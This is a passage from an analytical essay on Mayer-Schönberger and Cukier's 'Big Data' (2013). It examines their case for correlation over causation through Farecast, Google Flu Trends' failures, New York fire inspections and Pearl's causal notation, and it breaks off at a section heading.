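# Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's "Big Data" (2013) and its case for correlation over causation

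## The book, its three claims and its reception

*Big Data: A Revolution That Will Transform How We Live, Work, and Think* (2013) is a popular book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier about the uses of very large amounts of data. Mayer-Schönberger was then professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Cukier was data editor of The Economist. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the American edition on March 5, 2013, and the trade reviewer Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argue that abundant data calls for three changes of habit: analysing all the data on a subject instead of a sample, tolerating errors in it, and often accepting that two things are correlated without knowing why. In a question-and-answer piece for Amazon, they denied being big data's cheerleaders and called themselves its messengers, but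 some reviewers disagreed.

"Big data" had no strict definition in 2013. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier trace the idea to engineers who had more information than their computers' memory could hold. People in industry usually described it by the analyst Douglas Laney's "three Vs", which Caltech dates to 2001: the volume of the data, the velocity with which it accumulates and the variety of its formats. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier instead define big data as the things one can do with data at a large scale but not at a smaller one.

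*The Rise of Big Data* (Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, 2013), a Foreign Affairs essay adapted from the book, estimates the world's stored information at 1,200 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Only a quarter of stored information was digital in 2000, but 98 percent was by 2013. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger put much weight on datafication, which means turning something that nobody had recorded as data into numbers that a computer can analyse. Scanning a book, by contrast, only digitizes it. With an anti-theft device in mind, Shigeomi Koshimizu, an engineering professor in Tokyo, datafied the way people sit. His team put sensors at 360 points in a car seat, scored the pressure at each from 0 to 256, and could then tell a handful of drivers apart with 98 percent accuracy.

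A sample is the part of a group that a researcher examines to learn about the whole, and in a random sample chance alone decides who is included. A correlation is a statistical association in which two quantities tend to change together. Causation is a stronger relation, in which changing one thing would change the other. Oram (2013), in *Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions*, picks out a good example of the difference from the book. Orange used cars turned out to be in better shape than used cars of other colours. A buyer can use that correlation to choose a car, but repainting a bad car orange would not improve its condition. The pattern might be a coincidence, or a third factor might explain both the colour and the condition; perhaps careful owners like unusual colours.

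### The three claims

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier describe sampling as a clever response to scarcity. Data were expensive to collect and process, so statisticians learned to make do with small amounts. They grant that sampling works well for simple questions. A pollster who questions several hundred randomly chosen voters on election night can forecast the result in a whole state. But the method fails when the pollster wants to know about a small subgroup, such as their example of single, university-educated Asian American women under 30.

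The usual margin of error for a percentage is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of people asked, or about 4 percentage points for 600 voters. If one voter in a hundred fits the description, the pollster has talked to six such women. The margin for them is about 40 points, so the poll contains almost no information about them. To get a 4-point margin for the women too, the pollster would need 60,000 interviews.

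Collecting all the data removes the difficulty. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier call this "N = all", where N is the number of cases. They add that people who have all the data can return to it later with questions nobody had thought of, instead of having to decide at the outset what to ask, as they would when collecting only a little. They admit that all the data is often out of reach, and recommend getting as close to it as possible. They compare taking a random sample in the age of big data to "clutching at a horse whip in the era of the motor car."

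Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argue that an analyst who has nearly all the cases can tolerate more messiness, their word for errors, gaps and inconsistent formats. Such an analyst has little sampling error, which comes from chance in which cases are sampled, and so can accept more measurement error, which comes from wrong or imprecise records. When data was scarce, every figure mattered and people were right to check each one carefully. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier compare a small shop, which can count its takings to the last penny at night, with a national economy, whose output nobody would try to count that way. Their main example is Google's translation software, which learned from billions of pages of very uneven quality. They still consider plainly false data unacceptable. Their argument looks sound for errors that fall on both sides of the truth, since these tend to cancel in a large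 total. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier have much less to say about those.

The most contentious claim is that people should often stop asking why. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier do not deny that causes are worth knowing, but they think that causes are hard to establish, since a proper experiment is slow and expensive, and that intuition is a poor substitute. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts quick, automatic thought with slow, methodical thought. In passages that the management writer Peters (2013) reproduces in *From Outraged to Open-minded*, they use this contrast to argue that people usually rely on fast thought and so "see" causes that are not there. A computer, by contrast, can find correlations quickly and cheaply, including ones that no one would have thought to test. A good correlation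 supplies a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe.

The standard example is the delivery company UPS, which fits sensors to its vehicles and looks for patterns of heat or vibration that have preceded breakdowns. UPS can then replace a part before it fails on the road, though the sensor readings do not explain what is wrong with it. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier find the same logic in New York City's choice of which buildings to inspect for fire risk, and in Walmart's discovery that Pop-Tarts sell well before a hurricane. In each case, someone can act on knowing what is likely to happen. They also offer a bolder, hypothetical example. If millions of medical records showed that cancer patients who took some combination of aspirin and orange juice went into remission, the exact cause might matter less than the patients' survival.

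Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier still see a role for causal explanation, though their tone is uneven. In the essay they write that a cause people think they have found is often "nothing more than a self-congratulatory illusion", but they also state that "causality won't be discarded, but it is being knocked off its pedestal". They want controlled experiments and carefully prepared data for jobs such as designing a critical aircraft part, and they expect researchers to use correlations to decide where to look for causes. The claim to test is therefore the milder one, that for many everyday purposes knowing what happens is enough, and the search for why can come afterwards or not at all.

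### Farecast

The book opens with Google Flu Trends, Google's system for estimating current flu levels from search queries, then turns to air fares. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was flying to his brother's wedding when he learned that the passenger next to him had bought a ticket later and paid less (about $70 less, according to a 2007 story from AUTM, an association of people who license university inventions). Airlines set fares by secret formulas, but Etzioni decided he did not need to work them out if he could predict whether a given fare would go up or down.

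USC Viterbi's *To buy, or not to buy* (2003), a university announcement, describes programs that Etzioni and his colleagues used to look up six airlines' fares every three hours on two non-stop routes, Los Angeles to Boston and Seattle to Washington. One Los Angeles–Boston round trip ranged from $275 to $2,524. Etzioni, Tuchinda and colleagues (2003), in *To buy or not to buy*, report that they gathered over 12,000 prices in 41 days and used them to train a model named Hamlet. Its advice on when to buy and when to wait saved 341 simulated passengers $198,074. Perfect knowledge of future prices would have saved $320,572, so Hamlet achieved about 62 percent of the possible savings. The university's announcement reports a higher figure, nearly 89 percent with 607 passengers, but the paper seems more reliable.

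Hamlet became a company, Farecast, which Microsoft bought in 2008 and built into its search engine Bing. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier write that by then Etzioni had obtained an airline industry database covering every seat on most American routes over a year, and Farecast based its predictions on nearly 200 billion price records. They report that by 2012 Farecast's predictions were right 75 percent of the time and saved travellers an average of $50 a ticket. They call Farecast "the epitome of a big-data company", a phrase that Espinal (2013) quotes in an academic review.

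Farecast is a good example of the case for more data. Six weeks of fares on two routes are no help to someone flying from Denver to Tampa in November, just as six women were too small a sample for the pollster. Records of almost every seat provide a separate price history for each route and season. Farecast also fits the case for correlation over causation. Hamlet's data did not include the number of unsold seats, which surely affects the fare, but a traveller only has to decide whether to buy today.

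The claim about messiness fits this example less well. Fares are exact numbers, and the main imperfection in the pilot study's data was that a program checking every three hours would miss some changes, because fares could change seven times a day. The traveller instead had to tolerate imprecision in the forecast, which was wrong one time in four by the book's figures.

Those figures deserve some caution. They resemble the ones that Farecast's chief executive, Hugh Crean, gave in 2007 in the AUTM story, which were nearly 75 percent accuracy and about $40 saved. A reviewer for the travel site SmarterTravel tracked several routes for a week and found the predictions right about half the time, although the sample was small. A hit rate is also hard to interpret alone. Etzioni told the writer of an article carried by MacSurfer that Farecast kept its "buy" advice to between 67 and 80 percent of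 its recommendations. If fares mostly rise as the departure date approaches, a traveller who always bought at once would also be right most of the time without using any data.

After Microsoft had dropped the predictor from Bing, the same writer tried a fairer comparison, using a similar tool from the travel site Kayak on 32 routes two weeks before departure. Kayak advised buying at once on 17 routes. On the remaining 15, following its advice saved money five times, and fares averaged 2 percent higher than on the first day. On the other ten, the fare never fell below its starting point, so there had been nothing to save. This was one small test of another company's product, but it suggests that the tool is modestly useful, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's account of travellers saving good money looks generous.

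Another worry from the start was that thousands of such programs shopping at the same time might change the prices they were predicting. "We'll cross that bridge when we come to it," Craig Knoblock, one of Hamlet's designers, told USC Viterbi when asked about this.

### Artificial intelligence and the "end of theory"

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier acknowledge that computer scientists class big data as part of artificial intelligence, specifically machine learning, but they think the label is misleading. In their view, the aim is to apply mathematics to huge quantities of data and infer probabilities, not to teach a computer to think like a person. For example, a computer might infer the probability that an email is spam, or that a jaywalker will get across the road in time if a self-driving car slows a little. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger add that experts in artificial intelligence had spent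 decades failing to teach computers to drive or translate, and that the new approach was to supply enough data for the computer to work out, for instance, which French word is the likelier translation of "light". Most people now use "artificial intelligence" to mean language models, which learn to predict likely words from enormous amounts of text. This is much closer to the approach Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier recommended than to the one they rejected.

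Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, had gone a good deal further than Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier five years earlier, in *End of Theory* (2008). He argued that scientists build models because for most of history they had nothing better, and that the models keep turning out wrong. Quantum mechanics displaced Newton's physics but is itself only another model, and biologists have found heredity far more complicated than the dominant and recessive genes taught in school. Google, by contrast, ranks web pages by counting the links to them, without any account of why one page is better than another. In his view, science could do the same with enough data. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote, and the old routine of hypothesis, model and test "is becoming obsolete".

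Anderson's best example was the work of the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and counted thousands of new species from sequences that matched nothing in the database. It is an odd example, because inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence requires a fair amount of genetics.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also reply that big data relies throughout on theories from statistics, mathematics and computer science. They decline to announce the end of theory, though they credit Anderson with "raising the right questions". They differ from him less than this suggests, because the theories they keep concern how to analyse data. They are content to do without the kind he wanted to drop, a theory of the subject itself (why airlines raise fares, why people search for cough remedies). They even count its absence as an advantage, because it frees the analyst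 from the habits of a field. Peters, who had been "outraged" by Anderson's article, came away from their book open-minded.

### Reception

Garamond Agency, a literary agency, lists *Big Data* as a New York Times bestseller with translations into 18 languages. The Financial Times and Goldman Sachs also put it on the longlist for their annual business book prize in 2013, as the blog Attraverso noted in a sceptical review. Bodanis, writing in the Literary Review (*Viral Statistics*), accepted that Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had identified a fundamental shift in government, business and "even our view of causality".

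Current events helped the book's reception. Kakutani (2013) reviewed it in the New York Times on June 10, days after newspapers had revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In her *Books of The Times* review, titled "Watched by the Web", she called the book "illuminating and very timely" and dwelt on its chapters about lost privacy and about punishing people for what an algorithm predicts they will do. She also credited Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier with recognizing the limits of numbers, and reported their view on correlation and causation without challenging it.

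Others objected, and a commentator on the site The Living Library soon called correlation versus causation the "backlash theme-of-the-month". Tempini, then a doctoral student in information systems at the London School of Economics, complained that the promised revolution came down to "a thin collection of happy-ending business stories". Tempini also considered the image of scientists obsessed with causes and exactness a straw man, since institutions had long relied on correlations. The more damaging objection is that the data can misrepresent what it is used to measure. Searches for flu remedies serve as a proxy for having flu, but plenty of healthy people search for them too, and collecting more searches does not separate the two groups. Internet users are also not representative of people who do not use the internet. Tempini added that a poor public policy may harm many people, whereas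 a poor book recommendation harms nobody.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil answered the Foreign Affairs essay in *The rise of big data, big brother*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She objected to N = all on the grounds that "it's never all". Even a pollster who questioned every voter leaving the polling stations would miss everyone who had stayed at home. This doesn't matter for forecasting the result, because people who stay at home do not affect the count, but it is a serious problem if the aim is to learn what the public needs. O'Neil worries that people with two jobs and a long bus ride are left out of one data set after another. Near the end of the book, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier partly concede that N is never all, writing that what anyone can collect will always be a tiny fraction of the information that exists.

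O'Neil's other example challenges the third claim. Suppose a company's records show that women it hired left sooner and won fewer promotions than equally qualified men. A model trained on those records will favour men. The correlation is real, and the prediction may be accurate, but the reason could be that the company treats women badly, and a manager who never asks why will go on hiring men and never find out. Oram, who liked the book, similarly feared that because police officers have long singled out Black and Hispanic Americans, using arrest records would lead them to do more of it.

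Not every critic thought causes indispensable. A writer in Scientific American's *So Far, Big Data Is Small Potatoes*, though irked by Cukier's enthusiasm, agreed that the link between smoking and cancer had justified anti-smoking campaigns before anyone understood exactly how smoking causes the disease. (A campaigner does need to believe that smoking causes it, of course, which is already more than a correlation.)

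Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier agree with their critics on more than it may appear, but three questions divide them. The first is whether a correlation that a computer has picked out of millions, with no theory behind it, will keep predicting when the world changes. Attraverso's reviewer, with the financial crisis in mind, doubted that it would. The second is when a correlation is enough to act on, since replacing a worn engine part is a different kind of decision from prescribing aspirin with orange juice. The third is whether having more data can make up for data that is full of errors or leaves out the people who matter most.

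## Google Flu Trends as a test of prediction without theory

Google Flu Trends, which opens *Big Data*, later became the critics' favourite example too. Google launched it for the United States in November 2008. The official US flu figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gathers reports from doctors and publishes them one to two weeks late, whereas Google had its search records within a day. Google's engineers let a computer choose which searches to count, and anyone could later use the CDC's figures to check how well this had worked.

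### How the system chose its search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008 and counted each one week by week in every state. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. The figure they wanted to match was the percentage of visits to doctors that were for influenza-like illness, which the CDC reported for nine regions. (This is only a stand-in for flu. As Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, point out, it does not necessarily follow actual infections with the virus.)

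They then tried every query on its own in a simple equation:

logit(I) = a × logit(Q) + e

I is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, a is a coefficient that the computer estimates, and e is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which converts a number between 0 and 1 into one without limits, so that a straight line can fit it. The 450 million models that Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier mention are all this one equation, apparently counted once for each query in each region.

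To score a query, the team fitted the equation to three quarters of the weeks in a region and compared its estimates with the CDC's figures for the remaining quarter. They did this four times in each of the nine regions. Each comparison produced a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that equals 1 when two series rise and fall in perfect step. The query's score was essentially the average of its 36 coefficients.

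Next, the team added together the searches for the highest-scoring queries and found that the top 45 gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting. All 45 concerned illness, including symptoms, remedies, antibiotics and complications like pneumonia. Nineteen of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu, with topics including "high school basketball", and adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the estimates sharply worse. By the engineers' own account the cut-off was automatic, though some critics have written that they removed the unrelated terms by hand. Rajan Patel, a member of the team, defended the wide search in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*, saying that they might have missed some terms if they had guessed at the most likely ones.

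Finally, the team fitted one equation to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions) and tested it on 42 later weeks that they had kept aside. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. This was an impressive result. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes the system as "97% accurate", but correlation doesn't measure accuracy in that sense. Estimates that were exactly double the truth every week would have a correlation of 1.

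The method was a little less free of theory than Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier suggest. Ginsberg and colleagues write that they would have counted it as evidence against their approach if the best queries had looked entirely unrelated to flu, so they used their knowledge of flu as a check. They did not intend the method to replace the CDC's reports, and they warned that a drug recall, or panic among healthy people during a pandemic, could push the estimates too high.

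### The 2009 pandemic

Within months, in the spring of 2009, a new pandemic strain of flu called H1N1, or "swine flu", reached the United States. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier write that Google's system then "proved to be a more useful and timely indicator" than government statistics and gave health officials an invaluable tool. The statistician Kaiser Fung quoted this claim in the Machine Learning Times article *Google Flu Trends' Failure Shows Good Data > Big Data* and rejected it, writing that the system had completely missed the pandemic.

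Google Flu Trends had a more mixed record in the 2009 pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written mostly by Google employees with one co-author from the CDC, found that the original model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 in the first wave, from late March to early August, even with two weeks of frantic news coverage excluded. Over the whole pandemic the correlation was 0.91, and the estimates peaked in the correct week of October but were much too low. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured flu-like illness above the normal level for the time of year and found that the original model picked up 3 percent of it in the first wave.

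In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one refitted to government statistics that included the first wave. The new version did reasonably well in the autumn, detecting about three quarters of the excess illness. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's claim is therefore defensible for the autumn wave, although the model by then relied on recent data from the system it was meant to outperform. The claim is wrong for the spring, when officials knew least about the new disease and an early signal would have been most valuable. Cook and colleagues had published these results a year and a half before the book came out.

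Their explanation of the failure is a problem for the idea of letting the computer choose the search terms. Nearly half the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications and their symptoms, including the popular misspelling "pnumonia". These had followed flu closely in past winters, but in 2009 people searched for them less than expected given the amount of illness. Queries containing the word "flu" supplied only 2 percent of the volume, yet the query "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures throughout the pandemic. Someone who had guessed that obvious query would have done better than the 45 the computer chose, although nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and searches for the names of flu strains did rise sharply and misleadingly.

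### Chance matches and winter matches

In a 2014 Science article that became the best-known critique of Google Flu Trends, David Lazer of Northeastern University and three colleagues diagnosed two problems. The first was overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in past data so closely that predictions on new data fail. They argued that searching through 50 million queries for a match to 1,152 data points was very likely to turn up terms with no real connection to flu.

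A smaller example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an analyst compares ten independent observations of flu with 50 million series of random numbers. For two unrelated series of ten normally distributed values, the probability density of the correlation coefficient r is proportional to (1 − r²)³. About 0.039 percent of that distribution, or one pair in 2,600, lies beyond plus or minus 0.9. Among the 50 million candidates, about 19,000 would therefore correlate that strongly with the flu figures but be useless for predicting them.

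Flu data are not independent. A bad week for flu usually follows another bad week, the nine regions tend to rise and fall together, and the data used for fitting covered only four flu seasons. The 1,152 points therefore contained much less information than 1,152 independent points would have. If Google's 128 weeks had been independent, correlations above 0.9 would practically never have arisen by chance, even among 50 million queries. Flu also peaks in winter, so any query that peaks every winter is likely to correlate well with it, and basketball queries ranked in the top hundred for this reason.

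The model did as well on the season that Google had kept aside as on the earlier ones, which suggested to Cook and colleagues that it was not overfitted. In the narrow sense they seem to be right, since the final equation had only one coefficient to adjust. But the season kept aside was another ordinary winter, and a query about basketball would probably have passed the same test. The more likely fault is that the system was partly measuring winter, which nobody could detect until an epidemic began in April.

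Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier warn, in a parenthesis in their chapter on correlation, that spurious correlations increase as data grow by orders of magnitude, and that this calls for special care. Adding candidate queries does make chance matches more common, but adding weeks of flu records makes them rarer, and Google had a great many queries and very few winters of records. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also write that when a correlation is strong, a real link is probable. That is reasonable when someone had a reason to compare the two things, but much less so when one of them was picked as the best match out of 50 million queries.

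### Two years of overestimates

The refitted system worked well at first and then began to overestimate flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up to the team's critique, repeats the critique's most quoted finding, that Google's estimate was above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 21, 2011 and September 1, 2013. The winter of 2012–13 was the worst. Olson and colleagues found that Google's national estimates peaked at 10.6 percent of doctor visits, three weeks after the CDC's peak of 6.1 percent, and overstated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.68. The two series were still closely correlated, so checking the correlation alone would have shown little wrong.

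Lazer's team also asked how well a forecaster could have done without Google. Flu levels change gradually, so a forecaster can project the CDC's latest reports forward and adjust for the time of year. The table gives each method's mean absolute error, the average gap between its estimate and the CDC's eventual figure, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Method | Before Google's 2013 redesign | 2013–14 season |
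|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Earlier CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

In the first period, projections from three-week-old CDC data alone were easily more accurate than Google's estimates, as Lazer noted in a summary. Adding Google's estimates to the CDC's reports reduced the error by a further quarter, partly because the combined method also corrected for Google's recent mistakes. The searches did contain information about flu, but Google had not used the latest public CDC figures to correct its estimates.

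The second problem, Lazer's team argued in *Mistaken Analysis* (2014), was that Google had changed what it was measuring. Flu Trends relied on a constant relationship between searches and flu, but the search engine kept changing. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches to its users, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might now see flu mentioned and click on it, which would add to the count of flu searches even though that person didn't have flu.

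Google instead concluded that heavy news coverage in 2012–13 had led worried people to search for information about flu, according to Scientific American's *Why Big Data Isn't Necessarily Better Data*. Lazer and colleagues doubted this because the estimates were already about 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012, before that coverage, and because the same version of the system had performed well during the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since Google had fitted that version to data from both periods. The evidence for Lazer and colleagues' own explanation is also circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu closely tracked the system's errors, and the timing fits, but only Google could have run the experiment needed to test the explanation conclusively.

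Google acted on its own diagnosis in the autumn of 2013 by redesigning the system to damp sudden spikes in searches caused by the news. The estimates improved, but they were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and Google's estimate of the season's peak was about 30 percent above the CDC's. Engineers can use a correlation while it lasts without knowing why it holds. When it fails, they have to either start asking why or find a way to fix it that needs no explanation.

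### Replies and successors

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier acknowledged the problem early, writing in Foreign Affairs that Google's system may have overestimated flu in December 2012, a reminder that "predictions are only probabilities and are not always correct". That explanation is inadequate. Errors that came only from uncertainty would fall on both sides of the truth, and 100 misses out of 108 on the same side point to a fault in the system. They give a better explanation in the same sentence, adding that internet searches change constantly and are vulnerable to outside influences such as media reports. This comes close to both of the later explanations, but it is hard to reconcile with their opening chapter, where they promise a better tool for predicting the next pandemic.

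Lazer and colleagues called Google Flu Trends "a triumph of big data engineering" in the same paper that found it was still performing poorly, and they wanted people to use it alongside official data. Google eventually adopted this approach, announcing on October 31, 2014 that a new model for the United States would take the CDC's figures into account as the flu season progressed. The new model ran for only one season. *Algorithmic futures* records that Google quietly shut the system down on August 20, 2015.

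Yang, Santillana and Kou soon extended the idea in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), combining the previous year of CDC reports with 100 search terms. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data", and autoregression means predicting a series from its own past values. They re-estimated the model each week from the most recent two years of data, with a penalty on complexity that reduced the weight of unhelpful terms to zero. If people began to search differently, the weights would change within weeks or months. ARGO was more accurate than both Google Flu Trends and simply repeating the last official figure.

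This is the best available defence of Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier. A spam filter built in 2009 and never updated would be a poor test of spam filtering in 2014, and perhaps the flu system mainly needed more frequent refitting. ARGO adapts to changes in search behaviour without explaining them. But it needs a steady supply of official figures to train on, which doctors collect in the traditional way, and it can adapt only after a change has begun to show in those figures. It would have had the same difficulty as Google Flu Trends in the first weeks of a new pandemic.

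Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, went to the other extreme and used one data point. Their rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the share in the most recent week. They took the idea from psychological research on how people cope with fast-changing situations, and it forecast more accurately than Google Flu Trends had. The rule contains no more biology than Google's equation did, so its success is not a clear victory for theory over data. It also relies on a correlation, between flu in one week and flu in the next. Unlike Google's correlations, this one has a well-understood cause, since people with flu infect other people, and redesigning a search engine cannot disturb it.

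## When a correlation is enough to act on

Even a reliable correlation may be useless to someone who wants to change an outcome. A barometer falls before rain, but holding up the needle won't prevent rain. Whether a correlation is enough depends on what people intend to do with it, which varies a good deal among the examples in *Big Data*.

### Buildings, vans and babies

The strongest example comes from New York City, where some landlords illegally divide flats to fit in up to ten times the intended number of people, leaving the buildings prone to fire. The city received about 25,000 complaints a year about such buildings and had 200 inspectors, who went first to the complaints that sounded worst. Mike Flowers, the city's first director of analytics, hired a team of five to find a better way to rank them. The team took a list of all 900,000 properties, added records from 19 agencies (unpaid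 taxes, utility cut-offs, ambulance calls, rats) and looked for correlations with five years of fire records. From June 2011 they ranked the complaints every week and sent inspectors to the riskiest 5 percent. The share of visits in which inspectors ordered people out of the building rose from 13 percent to over 70 percent.

The gain is impressive, but it measures only how often inspectors found a building dangerous enough to empty. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier do not report whether New York had fewer fires afterwards, or how many of the other 95 percent of complaints involved dangerous buildings. Inspectors may also have been quicker to empty a building the computer had flagged, though that could hardly explain a fivefold rise.

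Flowers's team also went out with the inspectors. One veteran could tell at a glance that a building would be fine, and the team worked out that the clue was its new brickwork, which suggested that the owner looked after the place. Adding permits for brickwork improved the predictions. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger write that none of the characteristics in the database caused fires. That seems too strong for a building's age, since old wiring can start a fire, but it is surely right about the brickwork, since paying for new brickwork everywhere would not have reduced the number of fires.

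UPS used to replace certain parts after two or three years, whether or not they had worn out. Once it began monitoring the parts in its 60,000 American vehicles, it could wait until they needed replacing, which saved millions of dollars. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier base this account on interviews with a UPS employee. They give no figures for breakdowns avoided or for sound parts that the system flagged by mistake.

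The medical example is more ambitious. Carolyn McGregor of the University of Ontario Institute of Technology, working with IBM and several hospitals, developed software that follows 16 streams of data on premature babies, about 1,260 readings a second. It can detect signs of infection 24 hours before symptoms appear. A baby's vital signs often become very steady before a serious infection, which a doctor might take for good news. In the book, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier conclude that big data saves lives. In their essay, they more cautiously predict that the technique will "eventually" help doctors save lives.

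The caution was justified, because the evidence they describe concerns vital signs and infections, not deaths. Early warnings might save babies, but false alarms might lead to needless treatment. In *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (2011), Moorman and colleagues tested a different monitor, which scores abnormal patterns in the heartbeat. They randomly assigned about 3,000 very small babies to have their scores shown to doctors or hidden. When doctors saw the scores, 8.1 percent of the babies died, compared with 10.2 percent when the scores were hidden. The monitor could produce warnings from a correlation alone, but it took this experiment to show that displaying them reduced deaths.

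For prediction alone, the book's best evidence probably comes from Con Edison, an electricity company whose manhole covers sometimes blow off when cables underneath catch fire. The statistician Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues used records up to mid-2008 to rank manholes in the Bronx by risk. The top 10 percent of their list included 44 percent of the manholes that had serious incidents in 2009.

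Amazon compared sales from its editors' reviews with sales from automated recommendations, found that the recommendations sold far more, and disbanded the editorial team. Walmart moved Pop-Tarts to the front of its stores when a hurricane was coming and sold many more. Both companies tried something and tracked sales, so they had some evidence about cause and effect, even if they never learned why customers bought more.

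The retailer Target is said to have worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of about two dozen products, including unscented lotion. The journalist Charles Duhigg tells the famous story of a father in Minnesota who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and later learned that she was pregnant. One correct guess does not show how many women received the coupons by mistake. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier note in an endnote that Target disputed press accounts of its methods but would not say what they got wrong.

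### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains why correlations work so well in cases like New York's. It describes a policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, only needs to know whether rain is likely.

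They express the difference in an equation. Let X be the action, Y the outcome that matters (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of doing slightly more of X is:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which may depend on the outcome, Y. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so deciding whether to carry one requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This effect is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the weather, but the value of a rain dance depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

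The umbrella decision does require some causal knowledge, since people have to know that umbrellas keep them dry, but they don't need a new study to learn that. The same goes for the mechanics at UPS and for the inspectors, who already knew that emptying an overcrowded building protects the people in it. Correlation was enough in these cases because the remedy was already familiar and the hard part was deciding where to apply it.

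Choosing whom to help is harder when the remedy works better for some people than for others. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier describe a score from the credit-rating company FICO that uses facts such as car ownership to predict which patients will fail to take their medicine, so that they can be sent reminders. But the people least likely to take their pills may also be the least likely to respond to a reminder, and the score does not measure how they would respond. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business draws a similar distinction for hip replacements. A model can identify patients who will probably die too soon to benefit, but working out which of the others would benefit most is much harder.

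### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl's *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009) uses different notation for observing something and making it happen. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that someone observes X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y given that someone makes X happen, which is called an intervention. If the grass is wet, it is more likely to have rained, so P(rain | wet grass) is higher than P(rain). But wetting the grass with a hose doesn't affect the weather, so P(rain | do(wet grass)) equals P(rain).

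Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier write that causal relations, unlike correlations, are hard to express in ordinary equations. Pearl agrees, and illustrates the problem with a device that doubles an input X to get Y and then adds 1 to get Z:

Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1

Suppose an engineer forces Y to be 0. The first equation no longer applies, because the engineer now controls Y, but the second still does, so Z becomes 1. In a different device, Z determines Y and Y determines X. Its equations are Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2, which are algebraically the same as the first pair. Forcing Y to be 0 in this device makes X equal to 0 and leaves Z free to take any value. An engineer can't tell the two devices apart from the equations alone, and also needs a diagram that shows which quantity determines which, and therefore which equation to delete.

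So the statement is correct, but it is a weak reason for giving up on causes. Pearl responded to the difficulty by extending the mathematics with diagrams, the do symbol and rules for calculating with it. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier credit him in an endnote with a pragmatic approach to analysing possible causes, but they don't use his work in their argument.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also point out that some experiments on causes would be unethical. Pearl offers a partial way around this, which he illustrates with the dispute over smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. If that were the whole explanation, P(cancer | do(smoke)) would equal P(cancer), and banning cigarettes would not prevent any cases. Researchers cannot tell from records of smoking and cancer alone whether he was right, because his theory and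 the theory that smoking causes cancer can both fit them perfectly. But if smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, researchers who also measure the tar can calculate the effect of smoking without an experiment. They need some knowledge of the lungs to justify those two assumptions.

### Repainting the cars

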